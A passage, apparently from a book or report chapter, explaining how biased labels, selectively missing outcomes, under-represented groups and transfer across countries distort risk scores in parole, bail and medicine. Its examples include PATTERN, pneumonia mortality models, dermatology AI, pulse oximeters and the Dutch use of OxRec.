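Mayson, a law professor, compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than White people in the training data, the model will predict that they will do so again. She writes that the arrest rates might differ because police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. In that case the label is distorted, and she argues that developers should find a better one, or not predict serious crime at all if they can't find data that fairly represent it. The rates might also differ because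 poverty and segregation have led to real differences in offending. Changing the model would then only hide those differences, and she argues that officials should respond to high scores with support rather than detention. She does not think that abandoning scores would help in either case, because judges who predict by intuition draw on the same past.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that prejudice in the data can also have the opposite effect, lowering a group's risk scores. The paper's example is police searches for contraband. Suppose half of the Black pedestrians in a city behave suspiciously, and 20% of these carry contraband, compared with 4% of the rest. The police see the behaviour but do not record it. Unprejudiced officers search only the suspicious half and find contraband on 20% of them, so a model trained on those searches will predict 20% for Black pedestrians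 in general. Officers prejudiced enough to search every Black pedestrian will find contraband on 12%, so a model trained on their searches will predict 12%.

This "bias reversal" happens because officers decide who enters the training data (the selective labels problem) and act on facts that are missing from the model's data. The economists also assume that the outcome of each search is recorded correctly. The result changes if developers count everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. Searching more Black pedestrians then turns up more contraband in total, which raises the model's predictions for them. Their predictions also rise if developers train the model to predict who is searched.

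Rambachan and Roth used records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme. They simulated different degrees of prejudice by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained only on the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the two alternative models placed more.

A rearrest label resembles the version in which missing outcomes count as zero, because someone who reoffends without being caught counts as not having reoffended. Mayson's account is therefore the better guide for offences that police pursue more vigorously among Black people, such as drug possession, and scores for Black people will tend to be too high. Where police solve fewer of the crimes committed by Black offenders, as with assault in Memphis, the same mechanism makes their scores too low.

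Parole data may contain bias reversal as well. If a board demands stronger signs of reform from Black prisoners before it releases them, those it does release will be safer than their files suggest, and a model trained on them will give Black prisoners lower risk scores. Knowing that prejudice exists isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. That depends on who made the biased decisions and whether those decisions changed the label or only which people are in the data.

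### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The federal prison system uses a score called PATTERN, which the Justice Department developed after the First Step Act of 2018 required such a tool. Prisoners with low scores can use credits earned in prison programmes to leave earlier. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, which avoids the fault that COMPAS had in Broward County. For each sex, one scale predicts any recidivism and another predicts violence.

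The label for the general scale is an arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release, so it can reflect both uneven policing and technical violations. The violence scale counts only arrests for violent offences. The Act requires the department to revalidate the tool every year. The 2021 review by the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, found that the general scale overestimated recidivism for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, while the violence scale underestimated it for some prisoners from minority groups.

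The review measured these errors against PATTERN's own label. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same minor offence, the general scale overstates Black prisoners' risk of committing new crimes by more than the review found.

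## Outcomes missing because of earlier decisions

Even a perfect record of crime would not show what prisoners who were denied parole would have done if released. Similarly, medical records show how patients fared after treatment, but not how they would have fared without it. In both cases an earlier decision affected which outcomes are in the training data, so a model can underestimate the risk of the people who worried the decision maker most.

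### Prisoners whom the board kept in prison

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, which don't record their conduct in prison. Sixty of them behaved well, and 20% of these would reoffend if released. The other 40 behaved badly, and 60% of them would reoffend. The parole board knows how each prisoner behaved and releases only the 60 who behaved well. Twelve reoffend, so a model trained on released prisoners will estimate a 20% risk for prisoners with this file. If the board had released all 100, another 24 would have reoffended, making the rate 36%.

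No one can detect this error from the data, because the model is perfectly calibrated on everyone whose outcome is known, and more data on released prisoners would produce the same 20%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such a model estimates how likely the outcome is only among people an official has already selected, which is narrower than what its users want to know.

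The 20% score does no harm while the board still checks conduct itself, but it becomes dangerous if the board starts releasing everyone who scores 20%, because 40 of those 100 people have a 60% risk.

Adding conduct to the inputs would not be enough, because the board never released anyone who behaved badly and the model would have no such cases to train on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which researchers can work out a score's true performance from selected data. Among people with the same recorded facts, release must be unrelated to the outcome ("missing at random"), and every kind of person must have some chance of release ("overlap"). Researchers can then use released people to represent similar people who stayed in prison. If a board releases one in four prisoners with a certain record, each released prisoner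 with that record counts four times.

A board violates the first condition when it acts on facts missing from the file. Laws can violate the second. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

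Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 25% of those with asthma would die if sent home, intensive care cuts this to 6%, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records contain only the 6% and the 11%, so a model trained on them will treat asthma as lowering the risk of death. A hospital that followed the score would send these patients home, where 25% of them would die.

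The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the researchers could see the mistake in a single weight and change it.

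Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients. About 11% of the patients had died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

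People can catch such a pattern in an interpretable model only if they recognise it as wrong. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they could miss a less familiar error. The correct weight for asthma also can't be learned from the records and has to come from medical knowledge or other evidence. Testing the repaired model on the same hospitals' records won't show an improvement either, because the asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care.

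Whether the original model needs repair depends on how it is used. In a 2022 lecture, Caruana called it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die with the care hospitals normally give. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

Sometimes a treatment decision makes the outcome impossible to observe. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. If developers record all these patients as unable to recover, the model largely learns to predict when doctors limit or withdraw life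 support. Doctors who trust the model may then withdraw support from similar patients, whose deaths will seem to confirm its prediction.

For each of the 1,429 patients, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for these patients. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. This does not prove that either version is better, because the experts were guessing and may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment.

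### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Randomly assigning cases to judges offers a partial solution, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called contraction, which uses these differences in leniency to compare a model with human judges.

Suppose two bail judges each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court or are arrested again. The strict judge releases 70, and 11 of them (16%) do. To test a model, researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and remove the 20 with the highest risk scores. If nine of those 20 missed court or were arrested again, that leaves nine failures among the other 70 people, or 13%. The model then has a lower failure rate than the strict judge at the same release rate, and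 the comparison uses only known outcomes.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency among judges to study bail in New York City. In one simulation, decisions based on their model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The comparison with judges is fairer here than in many settings because, as *Man and machine* (2026) notes, the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A parole board may also weigh punishment, in which case releasing a riskier person is not necessarily a mistake in prediction.

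*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) states two assumptions that methods of this kind depend on. The first is that decision makers receive cases at random, which fails if a court sends its violent cases to a particular judge. The second is that the choice of decision maker affects the outcome only through the decision, which fails if lenient judges also attach different conditions to release, such as closer supervision.

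Contraction also can't assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. In the example, the lenient judge jailed ten people. Nobody knows what they would have done if released, and the model benefits because the judge had already removed them. Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under a range of assumptions about such defendants.

### Building a score from selected data

While contraction tests a finished model, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use differences between judges to build a better model. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If this judge received cases at random, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from judges with high release rates. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80%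 and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 16%, 18% and 20%, extending the straight line gives an estimate of 22% if everyone were released.

They estimate the relation between misconduct and each input in the same way, which gives them what they need to fit a linear model for all defendants. It also lets them compare Black and White defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning what they would do if released. In a linear model, the gap between the two groups' scores is

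Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

where βₖ is the weight of input k, and Γₖ is the difference in that input between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential. If Black defendants have on average 0.5 more previous convictions than equally risky White defendants, and each conviction adds 3 percentage points to the score, that input contributes 1.5 points to the gap. To remove it, the economists subtract 0.5 from the number of convictions for each Black defendant before fitting the model. They do the same with every other input.

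In New York City, a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new model eliminated this gap and reduced its mean squared error by 12.1%, because it also corrected for the missing outcomes. Misconduct still includes rearrest, so any bias in arrests remains in the label.

The method requires that defendants be assigned to judges at random and that enough judges have high release rates. The judges do not have to agree on which defendants are riskiest. When the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, the line has to be extended only from 90% to 100%. For a parole board that releases 20% of prisoners, it would have to be extended from 20% to 100%, and most of that would be guesswork.

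### When no lenient decision maker exists

Researchers can instead fill in some missing outcomes by assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one approach, which is to find cases that several decision makers would consistently reject and assume that those cases would have turned out badly. This is reasonable if the decision makers agree because they see a real danger, but it fails if they share a prejudice or are following a rule that has little to do with risk. Agreement among judges is not strong evidence by itself. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

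A more cautious approach is to calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest values that the data allow. In the parole example, 12 of the 60 released prisoners reoffended. If none of the 40 who were not released would have reoffended, the true rate for all 100 prisoners is 12%, and if all 40 would have, it is 52%. This range requires no assumption about the board, but it is too wide to be very useful.

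To narrow the range, researchers have to assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. If the prisoners who were not released are one to three times as risky as those who were, the rate lies between 20% and 36%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind for a score's performance, and lets the assumptions vary with the facts recorded about each person. If the assumed limit is too low, the range can exclude the true rate. For example, assuming that the 40 prisoners were at most twice as risky would give a maximum of 28%, when the true rate is 36%.

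### How large the gap was in New York parole

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, measured the problem with real parole data. They trained a model on 4,168 men whom the New York State Parole Board released between 2012 and 2015, when it granted parole in about 20% of cases. The model used 91 inputs to predict arrests within three years, and its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. They couldn't use contraction because they didn't know which commissioners had heard each case. It would have helped little anyway, because if the most lenient commissioner released 40% of prisoners, the outcomes for the other 60% would still be unknown.

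The researchers looked at 6,784 men who had been refused parole by the parole board and later left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted this group's overall arrest rate well. But it predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony, and the actual rate was 11.7%, which is 30% higher.

The researchers also used a change in the board's behaviour in 2017, when it granted parole in 31% of cases, apparently because of political pressure and new commissioners rather than any change in the prisoners. The model predicted that 15% of those released that year would be arrested within a year, but 17.6% were. If the whole error came from people whom the board would previously have refused, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted. This time the model's average prediction for violent arrests, 3%, was correct.

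These errors are much smaller than the one in the example of the 100 prisoners, where those who stayed in prison were three times as risky as the model predicted. One likely reason is that the New York board paid little attention to risk. Predicted risk was only weakly related to release, and some of the lowest arrest rates were among people who had committed the most serious crimes. About 1% of those released after a sentence for second-degree murder were arrested again for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those released after a sentence for third-degree burglary. When a board refuses parole because of the original crime, outcomes are missing for the people it keeps in prison, but those people are not necessarily especially dangerous and could even be safer than their files suggest.

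To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations on the assumption that every prisoner denied parole was twice as risky as predicted. They still found that the board could have released 49% of prisoners instead of 20% without increasing total or violent arrests. If the predictions were exactly right, the figure would be 80%.

That allowance is generous for the men whose sentences expired, who typically left prison about nine months after their last hearing. It is harder to defend for prisoners with a maximum sentence of life, because their sentences never expire and the comparison leaves them out. This group can be large. Laqueur and Venancio reported in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* that more than a quarter of California's prisoners, over 35,000 people, were serving life sentences that allowed for parole.

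### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Once officials or doctors act on a score, their decisions affect the outcomes used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

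The following invented figures, for 100 patients with each kind of tumour, show what happens to the model's accuracy.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the model now separates survivors from the dead more clearly. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict even worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours.

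If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them will have one. The model's AUC may then fall, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy might abandon a model that was helping doctors save lives.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But calibration would also have worsened if changing treatment had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In that case, their simulations produced harmful models whose AUCs rose even when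 the treatment effects were unremarkable.

Using parole scores can both change outcomes and prevent boards from observing them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this combination. If a board refuses everyone above a threshold, it will never find out that some of those scores were too high, and retraining the model on data from the people it releases won't correct them. If it releases people with high scores under stricter supervision, officers may catch more technical violations, which would make the scores look accurate.

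Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen clinicians have access to the model and others do not. Researchers then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients, without relying on the model's accuracy. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is less reliable, because other policies may have changed in the meantime. Randomised trials are also possible in parole. Laqueur and Copus cite an earlier study that used one to show that machine-learning risk assessments can improve release decisions.

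## Patients who are missing from the data or poorly recorded in it

A score can also fail people whose outcomes are all known if the training data contains too few cases from their group, or if the information recorded about them is less accurate than it is for everyone else. For example, few photographs exist of skin cancer on dark skin. Hospitals have plenty of oxygen readings from Black patients, but those readings are wrong more often.

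### How an overall figure hides a small group

Suppose developers test a parole model on 10,000 released prisoners, of whom 500 (5%) are women. The model classifies 80% of the men correctly (7,600) but only 55% of the women (275), so its overall accuracy is 78.75%. Its overall accuracy would be 80% if it did as well for women as for men, and would still be 76% if it misclassified every woman.

Reporting the women's results separately reveals the failure, but not very precisely. If 20% of the women reoffend, the test includes only 100 who do, and the estimated share of them that the model flags could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

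Small groups also have little influence on training, because the usual methods choose the weights that fit best on average. Suppose 5% of the people in the data are women, and each previous conviction adds 4 percentage points to a man's risk and 10 to a woman's. If convictions are spread similarly in both groups, a linear model with one weight for everyone will add about 4.3 points per conviction.

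### Skin cancer models on darker skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled the DDI dataset of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each confirmed as benign or malignant by biopsy. They grouped patients by Fitzpatrick type, a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sunlight that dermatologists also use as a rough measure of skin tone. They matched patients with dark skin (types V and VI) to patients with light skin (types I and II) by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could. They then tested three existing models, whose AUCs are in the table.

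| Model | Developers' own test | All DDI images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Part of the overall drop came from harder cases, since the DDI dataset includes rare diseases and contains only lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy. That can't explain the gap between light and dark skin, because the two groups had similar lesions. ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. When the researchers kept only common diseases, the gap in AUC disappeared for ModelDerm, which was trained on both White and Asian patients. It remained for the other two models, which were trained mostly on White patients.

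Cancers on dark skin were also harder to label. Developers often have dermatologists label training images by eye, so the researchers asked three dermatologists to judge the DDI photographs. By majority vote, the dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. A model trained on such labels would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as harmless.

Tests of newer, general-purpose models have produced conflicting results. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues showed the DDI photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026 and asked for the three most likely diagnoses (*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, 2026). Each answer earned three points for listing the correct diagnosis first, two for second, one for third and none for omitting it. On cancers, Gemini averaged 2.10 points for light skin and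 0.65 for dark skin, and ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69. Stating the patient's skin type in the prompt did not significantly improve either model's accuracy.

*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) found no such decline in 460 lesions from a different collection, divided equally among five skin tones. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a lesion was malignant 63% of the time for the darkest group and 55% for the lightest. But it was right only 56% of the time overall, which is little better than guessing because about half the lesions were malignant, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The pictures also came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that most patients don't own, and only six lesions in the whole collection belonged to the darkest of its original categories. The study therefore doesn't disprove the decline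 found with the DDI photographs.

An AI system that diagnoses skin conditions equally well across skin types may still give worse treatment advice for dark skin. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* (2026), two AI systems each diagnosed 87 images about equally well across skin types. The researchers then gave both systems the correct diagnosis and the patient's history, and asked for a treatment plan. Dermatologists rated the two systems' plans for light skin at 4.20 and 4.35 out of 5, and their plans for dark skin at 3.47 and 3.44.

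Developers often can't check for these gaps in their own data. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of the images in the datasets researchers examined had a skin-type label. Dataset documentation standards are meant to prevent such omissions.

### Pulse oximeters and missed low oxygen

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, shines red and infrared light through the skin. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared and less red light than blood that doesn't. The device picks out the part of each signal that rises and falls with the pulse, because that part comes from arterial blood, and calculates a ratio between the two colours. It then uses a curve to convert the ratio into an oxygen saturation. The manufacturer fitted this curve to data from volunteers whose oxygen levels researchers had lowered and measured directly. Skin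 pigment absorbs light too. The calculation is meant to cancel out everything that doesn't pulse, but it does so imperfectly, and a curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers may not suit people with dark skin.

Researchers reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in about 10,000 patients. They looked for "occult hypoxemia", which *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* defines as a true saturation below 88% despite a reading above 92%. Black patients had it nearly three times as often as White patients, according to a passage quoted in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*.

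Later studies mostly found a smaller gap in the same direction. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which the rate was 3.6% for White patients, 6.2% for Black patients and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports 5.8% for White children and 9.6% for Black children.

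The average error can be small even when the device misses many cases. In about 151,000 readings covered by the same review, oximeters read on average 0.6 percentage points too high for Black patients and 0.2 too low for White patients. But the errors varied more for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points compared with 6.3 for White patients. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would therefore leave much of the problem.

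*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, argues that nearly all the recent reports can't show which devices are at fault because they pooled data from several manufacturers. It is also unclear how much harm the errors have done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that Black patients probably have occult hypoxemia more often, but that the evidence was insufficient to show whether its clinical effects differ.

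Errors in the oxygen reading affect any score that uses it as an input. Suppose that among patients with normal readings, 4% of White patients and 12% of Black patients actually have low oxygen. If 30% of patients with low oxygen die, and 5% of the rest, the true risk of death at a normal reading is 6% for White patients and 8% for Black patients. If one in ten of the patients with normal readings is Black, a model that uses only the reading will estimate the risk at 6.2% for all of them, which is nearly right for White patients but about a fifth too low for Black patients.

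Using the oximeter reading as a label does more damage. If developers train a model to predict when a patient's oxygen reading will drop, the training data count the patient as healthy whenever the oximeter misses an episode. As with arrest records, checking calibration won't reveal the error.

### The dispute over race as an input

Developers can make a score treat groups differently by adding race as an input. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean.

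The kidney formula is the clearest case for removing race from a score. Doctors use age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The older equation also raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this adjustment rested on a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle and so more creatinine, and it delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. For example, it would have raised a Black patient's result from 18 to about 21, which alone would have kept that patient off the list of a transplant programme that accepted patients at 20 or below.

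The replacement equation, introduced in 2021, uses only creatinine, age and sex, with newly estimated weights. If average creatinine differs between groups with equally healthy kidneys, this single equation must somewhat underestimate kidney function in one group and overestimate it in the other. Its supporters can accept that because race is a poor guide to a person's muscle mass. Another reason is that doctors who need a more exact figure can measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on muscle.

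Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue for adjusting for race in a score that predicts colorectal cancer. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the disease and 7.2% said they didn't know, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found similar gaps in the medical records of 522,105 primary care patients, where how fully family history was recorded varied with race, sex and language.

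The researchers compared a model without race to one that included race and let the weight of family history differ by race. The first model multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for anyone who reported a family history. The second multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The single weight was therefore too low for White participants with a family history, and the first model underestimated risk for Black participants who reported none. Adding race improved calibration for both groups and raised the Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. It barely improved the ranking of participants by risk, raising the overall AUC from 0.606 to 0.613.

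Under-reporting is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose 10% of people have an affected relative, which doubles their risk, and half of them don't know it. About 5% of the people who report no family history would then actually have one. This would raise that group's average risk by only about a twentieth, so the recorded effect would fall from 2 to 1.9. A drop from 1.80 to 1.02 needs a further explanation, such as mistaken reports of the disease or chance (the 95% interval for Black participants ran from 0.75 to 1.34). Zink and colleagues accept that other effects may contribute, though their result held after they controlled for income, education and insurance. One weight did not fit both groups in these data, whatever the cause.

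Each argument depends on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. The case against the kidney adjustment assumes that overstating a patient's kidney function is worse than understating it. That is reasonable when the result determines access to a transplant, but less clear when a doctor is choosing a drug dose, since an estimate that is too low could leave a patient with too little medicine.

The case for adding race to the cancer score depends on the label being equally accurate for everyone. If doctors missed more cancers in Black patients, a model that included race would lower those patients' scores, and as with health spending, adding race would not repair the label. The case also depends on the gap in recording being the same wherever hospitals use the score. The participants joined between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres, so the weights could be wrong for a clinic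 that questions every patient carefully about their relatives. Finally, a high score has to help the person who gets it, as a high cancer score can when it leads to screening, whereas a high parole score can keep someone in prison.

### Whether more data closes the gap

The strongest evidence that further training can close the accuracy gap between light and dark skin comes from the DDI photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues continued training two of the models on some of these images. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 for light skin and 0.74 for dark skin, and HAM10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap closed, but both models remained far less accurate than their developers had originally reported, and all the new images came from one institution.

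Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, gave 554 of the DDI images to a custom version of ChatGPT, which then did no better than the ordinary version on the other 102. This is weak evidence against collecting data, because such a version normally uses the files it receives without changing the underlying model's weights.

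A more serious difficulty is that dark-skinned patients may be missing from the data along with the diseases they have. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on skin cancer images. Its balanced accuracy, the share it got right in each category averaged across categories, was 0.62 on familiar cancers. It was only 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as infections and inflammation. Guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. On the DDI images, the difference between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14, and the model did worst on the lightest skin.

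The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and each skin-tone group had at most 77 test images. But Kunwor and colleagues note that *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a commercial-scale system, also linked errors more to the patient's condition than to demographics. A clinic that mostly sees eczema and scabies would therefore gain little from a model retrained only on melanomas on dark skin.

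The form of the model can also limit how much new cases help. In the parole example, raising the share of women in the training data from 5% to 50% would move the single weight from 4.3 to 7, which is too high for men and still too low for women. The developers would need to let the weight differ by sex or build separate versions, as PATTERN's developers did.

Adding more cases does not fix poor recording, because extra oximeter readings, or extra photographs labelled by eye, would contain the same errors. The DDI images helped because each had a biopsy result. The equivalent for oxygen is an arterial blood test, but doctors order it mainly for patients they already believe to be seriously ill, so patients whose low oxygen nobody suspects are the least likely to get it.

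## Reoffending tools used in another country or decade

Accurate records can still mislead when officials use them to score people from another country or generation. The best-documented example is OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism), which University of Oxford researchers built from Swedish data. The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors and courts about suspects, convicted people and prisoners, adopted it in 2018 and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that the service had never applied the tool correctly.

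### Swedish weights for Dutch offenders

OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version has 13 inputs, including age, sex, previous violence, education, work, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. It estimates the chance of any new offence and the chance of a violent one, each within one year and within two years. For any offence, a risk below 30% counts as low and one above 50% as high. For violent offences, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

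Before adopting OxRec, the Dutch probation service asked the tool's developers to test it on Dutch data. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 people released from prison in 2011 or 2012 and 6,329 others whom the service had assessed in those years. Within two years, 44% of the former prisoners and 28% of the others had reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish prisoners, so the Swedish formula predicted far too many offences.

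The researchers corrected this by changing the formula's constants. These are the published formulas for any new offence within two years:

Sweden: risk = 1 − 0.2857^exp(Z)

Dutch prisoners: risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × (Z − 0.0392))

Dutch non-prisoners: risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × (Z − 0.0392))

Z is the sum of the weighted inputs, and exp(Z) means e to the power Z. If Z is zero, the Swedish formula gives a risk of 71%. The same answers give 54% for a Dutch prisoner, which is high, and 43% for a Dutch non-prisoner, which is medium. The multipliers 0.8604 and 0.7741 each shrink all the weights by the same proportion, so the inputs have the same relative weights as in Sweden.

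Fazel and colleagues had planned to re-estimate individual weights if necessary, but decided against it because the new formulas predicted about the right number of offences. That match is weak evidence for keeping the weights, since they had chosen the constants to fit these same people. The tool also ranked Dutch offenders less accurately, with an AUC for violence within two years of 0.68, compared with 0.76 in a separate Swedish sample. Among the Dutch prisoners, 60% of those rated high risk for any offence reoffended, and half of all those who reoffended had not been rated high risk.

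One likely reason is that 11 of the 13 inputs, by the Inspectorate's count, were defined differently in the Netherlands. In the Swedish data, for example, having work meant at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children, so an unpaid volunteer gets a weight that researchers estimated from people with paid jobs.

Education may be a more serious case. Only 6% of the Swedish prisoners were in the top category, which required at least 12 years of schooling, compared with 42% in the Dutch test data, where it required a secondary diploma. Being in this category lowers the sum for violence by 0.43, according to the weights in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023). For a Dutch prisoner whose other inputs add up to zero, that reduces the estimated risk of violence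 from 22% to 16%. Because the weight was estimated from a small, unusually well-educated group, it may be too strong for the much larger share of Dutch prisoners in the top category.

Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe later defended the tool in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (2022), calling the Dutch AUC a probable minimum because probation officers would record the inputs more precisely than the old data did. OxRec also lost less accuracy abroad than some older tools. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing violence, had an AUC of only 0.60 in a Belgian field study. But nobody can confirm that OxRec became more accurate in use, because the Dutch service did not revalidate it after adopting it.

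### Immigration, mental illness and neighbourhood

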